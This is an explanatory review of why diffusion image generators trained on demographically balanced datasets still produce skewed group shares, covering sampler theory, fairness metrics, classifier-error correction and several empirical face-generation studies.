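# Why balanced training data does not guarantee balanced outputs from diffusion models

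## How a diffusion model turns a dataset into images

A diffusion model is a neural network that generates new data by starting from random noise and removing it in many small steps. Image generators such as Stable Diffusion work this way, and so do some programs that produce synthetic records of patients or bank customers. Developers train the network on a dataset and expect its outputs to resemble that dataset, including in how often each kind of person appears. If half the faces in the dataset are men's, about half the generated faces should be too.

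The proportions in a model's generated images can be close to those in its training data without matching them. Hu and Pang (2023), in *PriSampler*, trained a diffusion model on 1,000 photographs of celebrities, half of them men, and found that men made up about 46.37% of the images it generated. They wanted to know whether an outsider who sees only the generated images can work out the make-up of the private training dataset, and an estimate within 3.6 percentage points is a success for that purpose. But it is an unexplained shortfall for someone who balanced the dataset to get balanced images.

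Skews in generated images matter because viewers may take the images as evidence of what is typical. Smith, Thirugnana Sambandham and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalizing Fairness in Text-to-Image Models*, cite user studies in which skewed images changed people's beliefs about how common a group is. An experiment in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* gives an idea of the size of such effects, though it used moving dots instead of faces. The 120 participants estimated the share of dots moving to the right while working with an algorithm that overstated the share by about 25 points. The estimates they entered before seeing the algorithm's answer rose from 0.62 points too high to 2.66. That shift is small compared with the algorithm's error, but the participants underestimated how much the biased algorithm had influenced them.

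One worry about synthetic records is that a skew could pass unnoticed into medical research. Baggio (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence‐Generated Synthetic Data in Healthcare*, describes a hypothetical researcher who generates artificial participants because only 0.5% of those in the dataset come from deprived areas, compared with 15% of the population of interest. Baggio argues that the resulting dataset could look fairer than the original while misrepresenting the group the researcher meant to add. The argument is ethical, includes no measurements, and uses older kinds of generative model as examples. Marchesi, Micheletti and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI mitigates representation bias and improves model fairness*, take the opposite view of synthetic health data. Either way, users need to know whether the generator produces the groups in the intended proportions.

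### Noise, denoising and the score

Training starts by spoiling images. To each pixel of a clean image x₀ the training program adds an independent random number, drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ:

x = x₀ + σε

Here ε is standard normal noise and σ is the noise level. A photograph looks grainy at small σ and becomes unrecognisable at large σ. *Elucidating the Design Space of Diffusion-Based Generative Models* (Karras, Aittala and colleagues, 2022) uses noise levels from 0.002 to 80 for images whose pixel values have a standard deviation of about 0.5. At σ = 80, a noisy photograph is practically the same as pure noise.

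The network, written D, receives the noisy image and the noise level and returns a guess at the clean image. Training adjusts the network to make the average squared error of that guess as small as possible:

E ‖D(x₀ + σε, σ) − x₀‖²

For a given noisy image, the guess that minimises squared error is the average of all the clean images that could have produced it, weighted by how probable each one is. At low noise, only one clean image fits, so the best guess is that image. At high noise, every image in the dataset fits about equally well, so the best guess approaches the mean of the whole dataset. If the dataset has equal numbers of men and women, that mean is a blur halfway between the average man and the average woman.

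From the guess follows the score, the direction in which a noisy image becomes more probable at its noise level:

score = (D(x, σ) − x)/σ²

The formula gives an arrow from the noisy image towards the network's guess, scaled by the noise. This arrow equals the gradient of the logarithm of the probability density, ∇ log p(x; σ), which is called the score. Song, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2020), in *Score-Based Generative Modeling through Stochastic Differential Equations*, built a general framework on the fact that the score is all one needs to know about the data to run the noising process backwards.

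The model generates an image by reversing the noising process. A program starts with an image of pure noise at the highest noise level σ, uses the network to guess the clean image, moves the current image a little towards that guess, lowers σ and repeats. In the simplest version, a step from σ to a lower level σ′ covers the fraction (σ − σ′)/σ of the distance to the guess, so the last step, down to zero, covers all of it.

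Karras and colleagues illustrate the process with a dataset simple enough to follow by hand, in which each item is a single number, either −1 or +1. Suppose the two values are equally common and stand for two groups. The ideal guess is then D(x, σ) = tanh(x/σ²), a curve that rises from −1 to +1 and crosses zero at x = 0. At σ = 0.5, a noisy value of 0.3 gets the guess 0.83 and a score of about 2.1, so the next step moves it towards +1. With no noise added along the way, every run ends at +1 if it starts above zero and at −1 if it starts below. The starting noise is equally likely to fall on either side, so the two groups appear equally often in the output.

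If a training error moves the dividing point away from zero by 0.09 standard deviations of the starting noise, the share that ends at +1 drops to 46.4%, about the figure that Hu and Pang found for men. This gives a sense of how small an error is enough to unbalance the outputs. It proves nothing about faces, because a colour image of 64 by 64 pixels consists of some 12,000 numbers, and the boundary between groups of such images is far more complicated than a point.

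### Deterministic and stochastic samplers

The sampler is the procedure that applies the trained network step by step, and the same network works with many samplers. In a deterministic sampler, like the one described above, the only randomness is in the starting noise, so the same starting noise always leads to the same image. A stochastic sampler adds fresh noise along the way and removes correspondingly more, so the same starting noise can lead to many different images.

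Song and colleagues proved that stochastic and deterministic samplers have the same distribution of images at every noise level. The stochastic sampler follows the score at full strength and adds noise, while the deterministic one follows it at half strength and adds none. The added noise spreads the population of images away from the probable regions, and the extra half of the score pulls it back at exactly the same rate. The two effects therefore cancel for the population as a whole, although each image takes a different path. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) concludes that with an exact score and an exact numerical solution, both samplers would reproduce the desired distribution at each noise level.

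The share of men among finished images is the total probability that the final distribution gives to images of men. If that distribution matches the one the training data came from, this share equals the share of men in the training data, so a balanced dataset yields balanced outputs under either sampler.

Real systems miss these conditions in three ways, listed in a footnote in *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (Lai, Song and colleagues, 2025). The starting noise differs slightly from fully noised data, though the difference is usually negligible. Training leaves an error in the score. The sampler also takes a finite number of steps, often 1,000 in older systems and far fewer in newer ones, while the theory assumes infinitely many. The training error is partly deliberate, because an exact score for a finite dataset would lead every run back to one of the training images. A model has to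 depart from the exact score to produce new faces, and the squared-error loss does not require it to keep the group shares fixed when it does.

### Models with and without instructions

An unconditional model generates images without instructions, so the user cannot choose which groups appear. A conditional model receives a class or text description along with the noisy image, and estimates the score of images that fit the description. The user can therefore control the shares of anything the description mentions. *When Does a Diffusion Model Decide What to Draw?* (Khilar, 2026) compared the two on CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes of animals and vehicles. The unconditional model generated too many horses and too few deer. When asked for equal numbers of each class, the conditional model produced them to within chance variation.

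This helps only with attributes that the description names. A request for "a doctor" does not specify sex or skin colour. A text-to-image system also has more parts in which a preference can arise, and Smith and colleagues describe three. The first is the text encoder, which turns the prompt into numbers and may already associate "doctor" with men because it learned from text and images on the internet. The second is the denoising network. Many systems also work on a compressed version of the image, and the third part, which does the compressing, may lose details of groups that were rare in its own training data.

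Conditional models usually run with guidance, an extra push towards the prompt during sampling. In the common form that Roos, Iakovleva and colleagues (2026), in *How I Met Your Bias*, set out, the sampler replaces the score by

(1 + w) · score with the prompt − w · score without it

where w sets the strength of the push. At w = 0 the sampler follows the conditional score as the network learned it. At any higher value it aims at a different distribution, and the argument for equal shares no longer applies even to a perfect network.

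### What counts as balanced

The standard measure of image quality has little to say about shares. Fréchet inception distance, or FID, comes from *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule* (2017). One feeds real and generated images through an image-recognition network called Inception, summarises each set of internal features by its mean m and covariance C, and computes

‖m₁ − m₂‖² + Tr(C₁ + C₂ − 2(C₁C₂)^½)

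A lower Fréchet inception distance (FID) is better. Karras and colleagues computed it from 50,000 generated images. Using few images makes FID too high, so scores are comparable only when they are computed from the same number of images. The formula doesn't use group labels, so a good FID is not evidence of balance. When Khilar corrected one model's class shares and cut its imbalance by more than half, as measured by one classifier, FID went from 12.93 to 12.98.

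An attribute with k values is balanced when each value makes up 1/k of the images or records. Hu and Pang adopt this target, which is 50% per value for an attribute with two values and 25% for one with four. Smith and colleagues call it demographic parity and contrast it with proportional representation, where the outputs should match a real population, such as the workforce in official labour statistics. The two targets can conflict. If 30% of an occupation's members are women, a generator that draws 50% women satisfies parity but exceeds their actual share by 20 percentage points. Existing models often meet neither target. The survey cites one study in which only 8 of 43 occupations came within ±5% of the actual US workforce.

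Nizam and Davis (2026), in *Who Defines Fairness?*, let the user choose the target rather than naming a correct one. The target can be equal shares, population statistics or some other set of numbers, and their system records the choice and checks the outputs against it. That seems the most defensible position, since no amount of data about outputs can settle which shares people ought to want. It doesn't settle how close to the target is close enough, a question that Smith and colleagues find most studies skip. Without a stated tolerance, nobody can say whether 46.37% men is a balanced result.

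Roos and colleagues note that some studies report that a model amplifies bias after comparing its outputs with real-world statistics, a comparison that cannot show whether the model increased the skew in its training data or only reproduced it. To find out what balancing a dataset achieves, researchers have to compare the outputs with that dataset.

A skew can enter at four points between the dataset and the reported percentage. First, data with balanced labels may still be uneven, because some labels are wrong or because the men in the collection are mostly old and the women mostly young. Second, the trained network may have learned a score that favours one group. Third, the sampler may add a skew through coarse steps or guidance. Khilar traces one model's class imbalance partly to the network and partly to a coarse sampler. Finally, counting the outputs can introduce a skew. Synthetic records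 have a column for each person's sex, but generated faces carry no labels, so Hu and Pang had to train a separate attribute classifier to sort them. Any face it mislabels is counted in the wrong group.

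## How attribute proportions are measured, and how measurements mislead

Researchers measure attribute proportions in a model's output by generating many images, labeling them with an attribute classifier and counting the labels. Hu and Pang trained a classifier for each attribute using ResNet-50, a standard image-recognition network, on celebrity photographs kept out of the diffusion model's training data. Roos and colleagues asked LLaVA, a general-purpose model that answers questions about pictures, whether the person in each image was male.

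Discarding images before counting can skew the measured proportions. Roos and colleagues discarded images in which a face detector found no clearly visible face, and images for which LLaVA answered neither yes nor no. This avoids meaningless labels, but if a model draws women's faces less clearly than men's, it also lowers the measured share of women. Researchers should therefore report how many images they discarded.

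### Measures of imbalance

The simplest measure is the difference in percentage points between the observed share and the target. Hu and Pang counted 46.37% men, which is 3.63 points below the target of 50%.

Teo, Abdollahzadeh and Cheung (2023), in *On Measuring Fairness in Generative Models*, describe the fairness discrepancy, which combines the differences for all groups into one number:

f = √[(q₁ − t₁)² + (q₂ − t₂)² + …]

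Here q is a group's observed share and t is its target, both as fractions. With two groups, f is the absolute difference between q and t multiplied by √2, so 46.37% men against a target of 50% gives 0.051. A balanced output gives zero.

Khilar uses the average absolute log ratio of generated to expected frequency. For k groups it is

(1/k) · [|ln(q₁/t₁)| + … + |ln(qₖ/tₖ)|]

For 46.37% men, the measure is 0.073. Small values are close to the average relative error, so the two sexes are off by about 7% of their intended numbers. The measure is much more sensitive to shortages of small groups. A fall from 50% to 45% adds 0.11 to the sum, while a fall from 10% to 5% adds 0.69, although both are five points. Since each measure emphasises something different, it is most useful to publish the raw count for every group, from which readers can compute any of them.

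### Chance error

Even a perfectly balanced model rarely produces exactly 250 men in 500 images. If the true share is p and the images are independent, the standard error of the observed share is

√(p(1 − p)/n)

where n is the number of images. At p = 50% this is 2.2 percentage points for 500 images and 0.22 for 50,000. About 95% of counts fall within two standard errors of the true share. A balanced model would therefore usually show between 45.6% and 54.4% men in 500 images, and between 49.6% and 50.4% in 50,000.

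Hu and Pang found that their estimates stabilized after about 500 images. That is enough to learn the rough make-up of a private dataset, but too few to detect a skew of three percentage points. To compute FID, they used 50,000 images for the deterministic samplers and 500 for the much slower stochastic one. They appear to have calculated the attribute shares from the same images, because every share for the stochastic sampler is a multiple of 0.2%, as any share of 500 images must be. The 46.37% share comes from a deterministic sampler. If it was measured on 50,000 images, it is 16 standard errors below 50%, and any sample larger than about 730 images would put it outside the 95% range around 50%.

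Roos and colleagues report Clopper–Pearson intervals for their shares. These intervals use the exact binomial distribution instead of the approximation above, and across repeated samples a 95% interval contains the true share at least 95% of the time. For 243 men in 500 images, the 95% interval runs from about 44% to 53%.

The average absolute log ratio needs more care because chance raises it above zero even when the classes are perfectly balanced. Khilar therefore reports the value expected from chance alone, which for ten balanced classes is 0.076 with 1,000 images, 0.048 with 2,500 and 0.024 with 10,000. For k equally common groups and n images, 0.8·√((k − 1)/n) is a good approximation and reproduces all three figures. A value of 0.05 for ten classes is therefore unremarkable with 2,500 images but clear evidence of a skew with 10,000.

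All these calculations apply to a single trained network. Retraining it from a different random start may change the shares by more than the standard error, and counting more images from the first network is no way to measure that change.

### Classifier error

More images do not remove the classifier's mistakes. Suppose the true share of men is p, and the classifier correctly labels a fraction s of the men and a fraction c of the women. The images it labels as men are the men it recognises plus the women it mistakes for men, so the observed share is

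q = p·s + (1 − p)(1 − c)

The same formula can be arranged to separate two effects:

q − ½ = (p − ½)(s + c − 1) + (s − c)/2

The last term is a shift that depends on the difference between the two accuracies. At p = 50%, this shift is the only distortion, so if the classifier is equally accurate for both groups, a balanced output is still measured as balanced, whatever the classifier's error rate. The factor s + c − 1 shrinks any real imbalance. With 88% accuracy for both groups, the factor is 0.76, and a true share of 90% is measured as 80.4%.

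Teo and colleagues confirmed this using collections of real photographs that they assembled with known shares of each group. One classifier labelled hair as black or not black, with accuracies of 88.1% and 88.7% for the two groups. Another labelled people as young or not young, with accuracies of 74.9% and 85.2%. The corrected columns use the method described below.

| True share | Hair: counted | Hair: corrected | Age: counted | Age: corrected |
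|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 80.3% | 89.9% | 69.0% | 90.5% |
| 80% | 72.3% | 79.6% | 63.0% | 80.4% |
| 70% | 65.4% | 70.5% | 57.0% | 69.8% |
| 60% | 57.5% | 60.2% | 51.0% | 59.5% |
| 50% | 50.0% | 50.4% | 45.0% | 50.6% |

The age classifier makes a 60–40 split look nearly balanced and a balanced collection look five percentage points off. For hair at 50%, the plain count happens to be slightly better than the corrected one, because the classifier's two accuracies are almost equal and its errors nearly cancel.

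### Correcting for classifier error

If s and c are known, solving the formula for p gives the true share:

p = (q − (1 − c))/(s + c − 1)

Teo and colleagues call their version of this Classifier Error-Aware Measurement (CLEAM). It averages the observed share over 30 batches of 400 images, inverts the formula and puts a confidence interval around the result. With more than two groups, the correction requires knowing how often the classifier mistakes each group for each of the others, and solving a system of linear equations.

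To test the method on generated images, Teo and colleagues had crowdworkers label about 9,000 faces from each of two older image generators, StyleGAN2 and StyleSwin. The crowdworkers labelled 64.2% of the StyleGAN2 faces as women, while a classifier with an average accuracy of 97% labelled 61.0% as women. The classifier correctly labelled 94.7% of women and mislabelled 1.7% of men as women, so the corrected share is (0.610 − 0.017)/(0.947 − 0.017), or 63.8%. The correction cuts the error from 3.2 percentage points to 0.4, or from 4.98% to 0.62% of the crowdworkers' share. Across four classifiers, two attributes and both generators, this relative error ranged from 4.98% to 17.13% for the plain count and never exceeded 1.83% after correction.

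The method also worked on diffusion models. For a model trained on a large collection of faces, the share of women was 57.0% according to crowdworkers, 58.5% by plain count and 57.1% after correction. The classifier here was CLIP, a network that matches images with written descriptions, which recognised women more reliably than men. For Stable Diffusion, the correction reduced the average relative error over four prompts from 5.75% to 0.44%.

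CLEAM's confidence intervals are less convincing than its corrected shares. Of its 16 intervals for StyleGAN2 and StyleSwin, 5 miss the crowdworkers' figure, whereas 95% intervals should miss less than once in 16 on average. One likely reason is that CLEAM treats the classifier's accuracies as exactly known, although they are also estimates. The plain counts do worse, since none of their 16 intervals contains the crowdworkers' figure.

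Teo and colleagues conclude that some published improvements in fairness may be unreliable because they are smaller than the measurement error. For example, two methods improved on an earlier one by 0.32% and 0.75% in relative terms. This argument is too strong, because when a study uses one classifier for both models, the classifier's error shifts both measurements equally and cancels out of the difference. Sampling error is a better reason for doubt. The 0.32% improvement is 0.14 percentage points, but the standard error of the difference would be about 0.3 points even with 50,000 images from each model.

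### When the accuracies do not carry over

Developers normally measure s and c on real photographs, because those have labels. But generated faces can be blurred or distorted in ways that make one group harder to recognise. Teo and colleagues used the crowdworkers' labels to measure accuracy on generated images and found it close to the accuracy on real ones. Even small differences matter, though, when the true share is near 50%. The 97% classifier was 3.6 points more accurate for men than for women on real photographs, but only 0.9 points more accurate on the StyleSwin faces. At a true share of 50%, the first gap would shift the measured share by 1.8 points and the second by about 0.5, so a correction based on real photographs would introduce an error of more than a point.

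A classifier's measurements are more likely to mislead when the same classifier helped to produce the images. Khilar used one classifier to steer a sampler towards equal class proportions, then measured the result with both that classifier and an independent one, which had 98.4% accuracy on real test images. The average absolute log ratio fell by 62% when measured with the steering classifier, from 0.134 to 0.051, which is close to what chance alone would give. It fell by 38% when measured with the independent classifier, from 0.119 to 0.074. The independent figure is more reliable because steering can exploit a classifier's mistakes as well as its correct judgements.

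An easy safeguard is to run the same classifier on the real dataset and compare the two counts, as Hu and Pang did for a collection of faces that had no labels for sex. If the classifier's error rates are the same on real and generated images, its errors cannot create a difference where none exists, although they still shrink a real one. The most direct remedy is to label a sample of the generated images by hand to estimate the classifier's accuracy on them.

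### Whether 46.37% could be an artefact

Chance does not explain the 46.37% male share if the count used 50,000 images. Classifier error could produce that figure from a balanced output, but only if the classifier's accuracy were 7.3 percentage points lower for men than for women, for example if it correctly classified 90% of men and 97.3% of women.

Gaps of that size exist, but most of those that Teo and colleagues measured for sex are in the opposite direction, with men recognised more accurately than women. On the same celebrity collection that Hu and Pang used, a smaller relative of their classifier recognised 97.9% of men and 97.6% of women. With those accuracies, an observed male share of 46.37% would correspond to a true share of 46.0%. With the accuracies from the StyleGAN2 example, 98.3% for men and 94.7% for women, the true share would be 44.2%, which is further from balance. CLIP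 is the exception, recognising 97.5% of men and 99.8% of women. Its accuracies would raise the figure to 47.5%, still short of 50%.

Another result from Hu and Pang counts against the imbalance being purely a measurement artefact. They trained a second diffusion model on the same photographs and ran it with the same sampler. The same attribute classifier found 49.37% men in its images, a difference of 3.0 points from the first model. Classifier errors shrink differences, so if the classifier is equally accurate on both models' images, the true shares differ by at least 3.0 points, and at least one is 1.5 points or more from 50%. The classifier's accuracy may differ somewhat, though, because the first model's faces were less realistic (its FID was 24.47, against 8.96 for the second) and may have caused different errors.

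On this evidence, the shortfall of men is probably real, though its size is uncertain by a point or two. Labelling about 300 generated faces of each sex by hand would largely settle the question. If the classifier is 95% accurate, the standard error of the difference in its accuracy between the sexes would be about 1.8 points, small enough to detect a gap of 7.3 points.

### The limits of labelling faces

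A classifier labels a face only by how it looks. For a photograph of a real person, that label may differ from the person's own account of their sex or race. A generated face belongs to nobody, so there is no such account to check, and "46% men" means that a classifier trained on people's labels labelled 46% of the faces as men. The correction has the same limit, because the crowdworkers' labels it uses as the truth are also judgements of appearance. Teo and colleagues acknowledge that human labels may bias the classifier.

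Most of these studies also classify each face as either male or female. Roos and colleagues say they treat gender as binary to simplify the analysis. An androgynous face then counts as a man or a woman, or is excluded if the classification is unclear. If a generator produces many such faces, a small shift in the classifier's boundary can change the measured share even if the images stay the same. Race is harder to count because its categories are disputed and more numerous. Seven categories allow 42 kinds of misclassification, and correcting the count requires an estimate of how often each occurs.

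## What models trained on balanced faces produced

Hu and Pang's 46.37% comes from one of three 2023 studies in which researchers trained diffusion models on balanced sets of faces and counted how many generated faces belonged to each group. The other two teams were more pessimistic. *Analyzing Bias in Diffusion-based Face Generation Models* (Perera and Patel) reported an extreme skew towards White faces, and *Gaussian Harmony* (Pal, Kannan and colleagues) concluded that balancing the data had made little difference. All three studies used early unconditional models, so their figures may not apply to current text-to-image systems.

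### How closely outputs follow the training data

Hu and Pang drew ten training sets from CelebA, a collection of 202,599 photographs of celebrities. Each set had either 1,000 or 50,000 photographs, reduced to 64 by 64 pixels, and men made up 10%, 20%, 30%, 40% or 50% of it. They trained 20 networks of four types. They trained DDPM and VPSDE on the sets of 1,000 photographs, and SMLD and VESDE on the sets of 50,000. DDPM and SMLD use a fixed list of noise levels, while VPSDE and VESDE are their counterparts with continuous noise levels.

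Hu and Pang ran all the networks with PC, a stochastic sampler. They also ran DDPM and VPSDE with two deterministic samplers, ODE and DPM, which their software did not support for the other two types of network. The table gives the percentage of men in the generated images for each percentage of men in the training set.

| Model | Sampler | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
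| DDPM | PC | 10.00 | 19.20 | 28.00 | 41.60 | 48.60 |
| DDPM | ODE | 6.66 | 14.49 | 24.47 | 35.77 | 46.03 |
| DDPM | DPM | 7.05 | 14.85 | 24.99 | 36.56 | 46.37 |
| VPSDE | PC | 11.00 | 20.80 | 28.20 | 41.00 | 49.20 |
| VPSDE | ODE | 10.19 | 19.11 | 27.93 | 38.14 | 49.75 |
| VPSDE | DPM | 10.29 | 19.18 | 28.16 | 38.57 | 49.37 |
| SMLD | PC | 7.80 | 15.60 | 28.20 | 36.20 | 52.00 |
| VESDE | PC | 6.40 | 14.00 | 23.20 | 37.20 | 50.20 |

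The table is good evidence for balancing. Raising the share of men in the training data by 40 points, from 10% to 50%, raised their share of the outputs by 38.2 to 44.2 points in every row. The balanced sets also had the smallest average gap between training and output shares, 1.6 points, compared with 3.4 points for the sets with 30% men.

The remaining gaps are systematic. Of the 40 output shares of men, 31 are below the training share, 8 are above it and one is equal. Men were the minority in most of the training sets, so generating too few men usually made the imbalance worse. When DDPM was trained on 30% men and used the ODE sampler, 24.47% of its outputs were men, a relative drop of nearly a fifth. When it was trained on the balanced set, the relative drop was about 8%.

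VPSDE produced a higher share of men than DDPM with both deterministic samplers and at every training share, by 2.0 to 4.6 percentage points. If each output share was measured on 50,000 images, chance would explain only a few tenths of a point. VPSDE also had the lower FID.

The difference between samplers is harder to judge, because each PC share was calculated from only 500 images. At a training share of 50%, all four PC results are within chance error of an even split, and DDPM's PC result of 48.60% is not reliably different from the 46.03% and 46.37% of the deterministic samplers. But for DDPM, PC gave more men than ODE at all five training shares, by an average of 4.0 points with a standard error of about 0.9, so the sampler probably mattered for that model. For VPSDE the average difference is only 1.0 point, which could be chance.

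The small training sets make VPSDE's good result harder to interpret. Hu and Pang computed FID against the training photographs. A network that reproduced its 1,000 photographs, each equally often, would therefore get an excellent FID, and its outputs would have exactly the same share of men as the training set, without it having learned to generate new faces. For DDPM, more data did not steadily narrow the gap between the training and output shares of men. With the DPM sampler and 30% men in the training set, men made up 25% of the outputs after training on 1,000 photographs, about 29% after 10,000 and about 26% after 50,000.

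Hu and Pang avoided the small-data problem by generating faces with publicly available models, which Karras and colleagues had trained on FFHQ, a collection of 70,000 faces from the photo-sharing site Flickr. Their classifier labelled 53.62% of the training faces as men, and between 52.55% and 54.85% of the generated ones. The share of young people changed more in one case, from 42.25% of the training faces to 38.28% of the generated ones. These comparisons are more trustworthy than the percentages, because Hu and Pang trained the classifier on celebrities. In the published FFHQ labels that Perera and Patel used, the share of men is 44.7%, about nine points lower.

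There is also evidence that changing the training data reduces racial bias. *Data Bias Mitigation and Evaluation Framework for Diffusion-based Generative Face Models* (Yu, Betke and Bargal, 2025) reports that adding KenyanFaceHQ, a curated set of high-quality images of Black people's faces, to the training data of diffusion models reduced their bias towards lighter skin. The aim was to correct a shortage of such images in existing face datasets, so the result supports adding missing groups but does not test whether equal numbers in the data give equal numbers in the output.

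### The skew towards White faces

Perera and Patel tested models trained on faces balanced for race, sex or age. They used FFHQ and FairFace, a collection of faces of people who are not public figures, sorted into seven racial groups. To keep the race comparison simple, they took only the 28,760 FairFace faces labelled Black or White. From each collection they drew subsets of 300, 700, 1,000, 5,000 and 10,000 faces, each balanced for one attribute. On each subset they trained a diffusion model and a generative adversarial network (GAN), an older kind of generator in which one network produces images while another learns to tell them from real ones.

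For each trained model, Perera and Patel generated as many images as the training subset contained, repeated this five times and averaged the shares. For the smallest subsets, this gives 1,500 images in total and a standard error of about 1.3 percentage points. Unless they retrained the model for each repeat, the effect of subset size cannot be separated from chance differences between training runs.

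The diffusion models trained on race-balanced subsets generated too many White faces at every subset size, and the skew became extreme at 5,000 and 10,000 faces. The GANs stayed close to an even racial split at every size. The diffusion models also skewed by sex, but in no consistent direction. The FFHQ models generated mostly women after training on 300 or 10,000 faces, more men than women after 1,000, and nearly equal numbers after 700 or 5,000. The FairFace models generated more women than men, increasingly so with larger subsets. The GANs generated nearly equal numbers of men and women when trained on more than 1,000 faces, but were skewed at 300 and 700.

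For age, Perera and Patel divided FFHQ into seven ranges with equal numbers of faces. The diffusion models sometimes kept these proportions, but with no pattern that held across subset sizes. The GANs kept most of the proportions but consistently generated too few people aged 11 to 20 or over 60.

Perera and Patel also trained diffusion models on the complete, unbalanced collections. The share of women rose from 55.3% in FFHQ to 58% in the output, and the share of White faces rose from 57.5% in the FairFace subset to 66%. For age, they report output percentages identical to those of the training data, but their discussion describes a fall in the share of people over 50, so only the direction of that change is usable.

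The poor quality of the race-balanced diffusion models casts doubt on the most striking result. Perera and Patel computed FID separately for each group:

| Training faces | Diffusion: White | Diffusion: Black | GAN: White | GAN: Black |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 62.86 | 70.54 | 112.81 | 121.99 |
| 700 | 68.26 | 80.20 | 79.66 | 79.31 |
| 1,000 | 60.05 | 68.38 | 69.14 | 71.99 |
| 5,000 | 90.91 | 105.87 | 28.31 | 25.69 |
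| 10,000 | 96.63 | 88.72 | 18.04 | 17.02 |

More training data and more generated images should both lower FID. They did for the GANs, but the diffusion models had higher FIDs when trained on 5,000 and 10,000 faces than on 1,000. A shortage of generated images cannot explain this, because the diffusion model trained on 10,000 faces generated more White faces than the GAN did, yet its FID for them was 96.63, compared with the GAN's 18.04.

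Perera and Patel trained the same kind of diffusion model on 10,000 FairFace images balanced for sex instead of race. Its FID was 48.07 for men and 49.11 for women, about half that of the race-balanced model, so the dataset and the type of network do not by themselves explain the race-balanced model's high FID. This suggests that the race-balanced training runs went badly. If so, the extreme skew was a result from failed models, and a developer would have noticed the poor image quality before measuring the racial balance of the outputs.

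Poor quality alone does not produce a skew, though. The GAN trained on 300 faces had the worst scores in the table and still produced faces of the two races in similar numbers. The diffusion models may have failed in a particular way, for instance by making faces too pale. The classifier could then have added to the skew, because its 97% accuracy on real photographs may not hold for images with an FID near 100.

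### Uneven copying

Perera and Patel suggest that uneven copying of training faces explains some of the skews. Diffusion models trained on few images often reproduce them, and Perera and Patel found close matches to training faces in the output, especially for the smallest subsets. Their models copied some faces more often than others, so the groups those faces belonged to made up a larger share of the output.

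If a model trained on 150 men and 150 women reproduced only 30 of these faces, all equally often, and sex played no part in which ones, the share of men among those 30 would have a standard deviation of about 8.7 percentage points. A split of 59% to 41% would therefore not be unusual. Which sex was overrepresented would be random and could change with each new subset, as it did for FFHQ.

Copying also explains why the diffusion models had a lower FID than the GANs at 300 faces, since copies closely resemble the training data. It doesn't explain the race skew at 10,000 faces. Copying is rarer in larger sets, and if a model reproduced only 1,000 of the 10,000 faces regardless of race, the standard deviation of the White share would be about 1.5 percentage points. To generate an extreme surplus of White faces, the model would have to copy them preferentially, and copying alone doesn't explain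 why it would.

### Whether the direction of the skew is predictable

Pal and colleagues also used FairFace and FFHQ, but kept all the racial groups in FairFace and combined them into White, Black and other. They divided age at 40. Their balanced subsets had equal shares of each group, and their models were much better than those in Perera and Patel's study, with an FID between 19 and 31 for each group.

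The skew persisted with better quality. After training on balanced subsets, the FairFace models generated more men than women, more young people than old, and too many White faces. The FFHQ models generated more women than men and, again, too many young people. Pal and colleagues took these results to confirm Perera and Patel's findings.

The two studies agree on White faces in FairFace but disagree on sex. With balanced FairFace data, Perera and Patel found that their models generated too many women, whereas Pal and colleagues found too many men. Perera and Patel's own results were also mixed. Their model trained on the full Black and White part of FairFace, which was 51.4% male, generated 54% men, while their models trained on exactly 50% men generated mostly women. A 1.4-point change in the training data could hardly have caused this reversal. The models also differed in their training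 images, network design and chance variation in training, any of which could have caused it.

In Pal and colleagues' results, the skews in sex and age after balancing are in the same direction as the imbalances in the original collections. A network trained only on balanced faces cannot have learned the original proportions, but the classifier could have, because Pal and colleagues trained a single classifier on the unbalanced training images of both collections. Such a classifier tends to assign unclear faces to the larger group. In the unbalanced experiments, Pal and colleagues allowed for this by comparing the output with the classifier's count of real photographs. For the balanced experiments, their charts compare the output with exactly 50% or 33.33%, so any bias in the classifier remains in the result.

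This explanation fits the surplus of young people best, because many faces are close to the age cutoff of 40. It fits the results for sex less well, because the same classifier counted too many men in one set of outputs and too many women in the other, which a constant bias towards one sex cannot explain. It does not fit the surplus of White faces at all. Most faces in the original FairFace belong to the combined "other" group, so a classifier that favoured the larger group would have overcounted that group instead.

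Pal and colleagues' conclusion that balancing had little effect is stronger than their evidence supports. They showed that some skew remained after balancing, not that the outputs failed to respond to the data. In Hu and Pang's table, the outputs shifted almost point for point with the training data. Pal and colleagues balanced their data by discarding images, which worsened FID. For women's faces in FFHQ, for example, it rose from 14.02 with the full collection to 19.02 with the balanced subset. They attribute such differences to the smaller number of training images.

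### Larger models and the comparison with GANs

The closest recent test uses far more data. In *Bias Analysis in Unconditional Image Generative Models*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained diffusion models on CelebA's standard training set, about 160,000 photographs, without balancing it. They then used the same classifier to compare 10,000 generated images with about 20,000 photographs withheld from training. The test therefore measures how closely a model reproduces whatever proportions its training data had.

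Most shifts were small. For attributes with a clear dividing line, such as sex and eyeglasses, the average shift fell to 0.71 percentage points during training. For graded attributes, such as youth and smiling, it was never below 3.25 points. The average for clear-cut attributes makes the models look somewhat better than they are, because many of these attributes, such as baldness and hats, are rare. A loss of 0.71 points would barely change the share of men, but it would remove over a third of a group that makes up 2% of the data. The withheld photographs also show different celebrities from the training set, so part of each shift may come from differences between the two sets.

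Zhang and colleagues explain the larger shifts by the classifier's dividing line. The classifier gives each face a score x and labels it "young" if the score is above a threshold t. If f(x) describes how the scores are distributed and the generator raises every score by a small amount δ, the share labelled young changes by

∫ f(x) dx, from t − δ to t

When classifier scores rise slightly, the number of faces that change label depends on how many had scores just below the threshold. Many faces look neither clearly young nor clearly old, so a slight change in apparent age changes the label of many of them. Few faces have scores near the threshold for sex, so a shift of the same size changes hardly any labels. Some of the surplus of young people in the 2023 studies could therefore come from generated faces looking slightly younger or smoother overall, without the model underrepresenting older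 people as a group.

Zhang and colleagues found that BigGAN, a GAN from 2018, shifted the proportions considerably more than their largest diffusion model, although the two were similar in image quality. This is the opposite of what Perera and Patel found about GANs. A smaller diffusion model shifted the proportions about as much as BigGAN did. Zhang and colleagues suggest that BigGAN underwent mode collapse, a common failure of GANs in which the generator produces only part of the variety in its training data.

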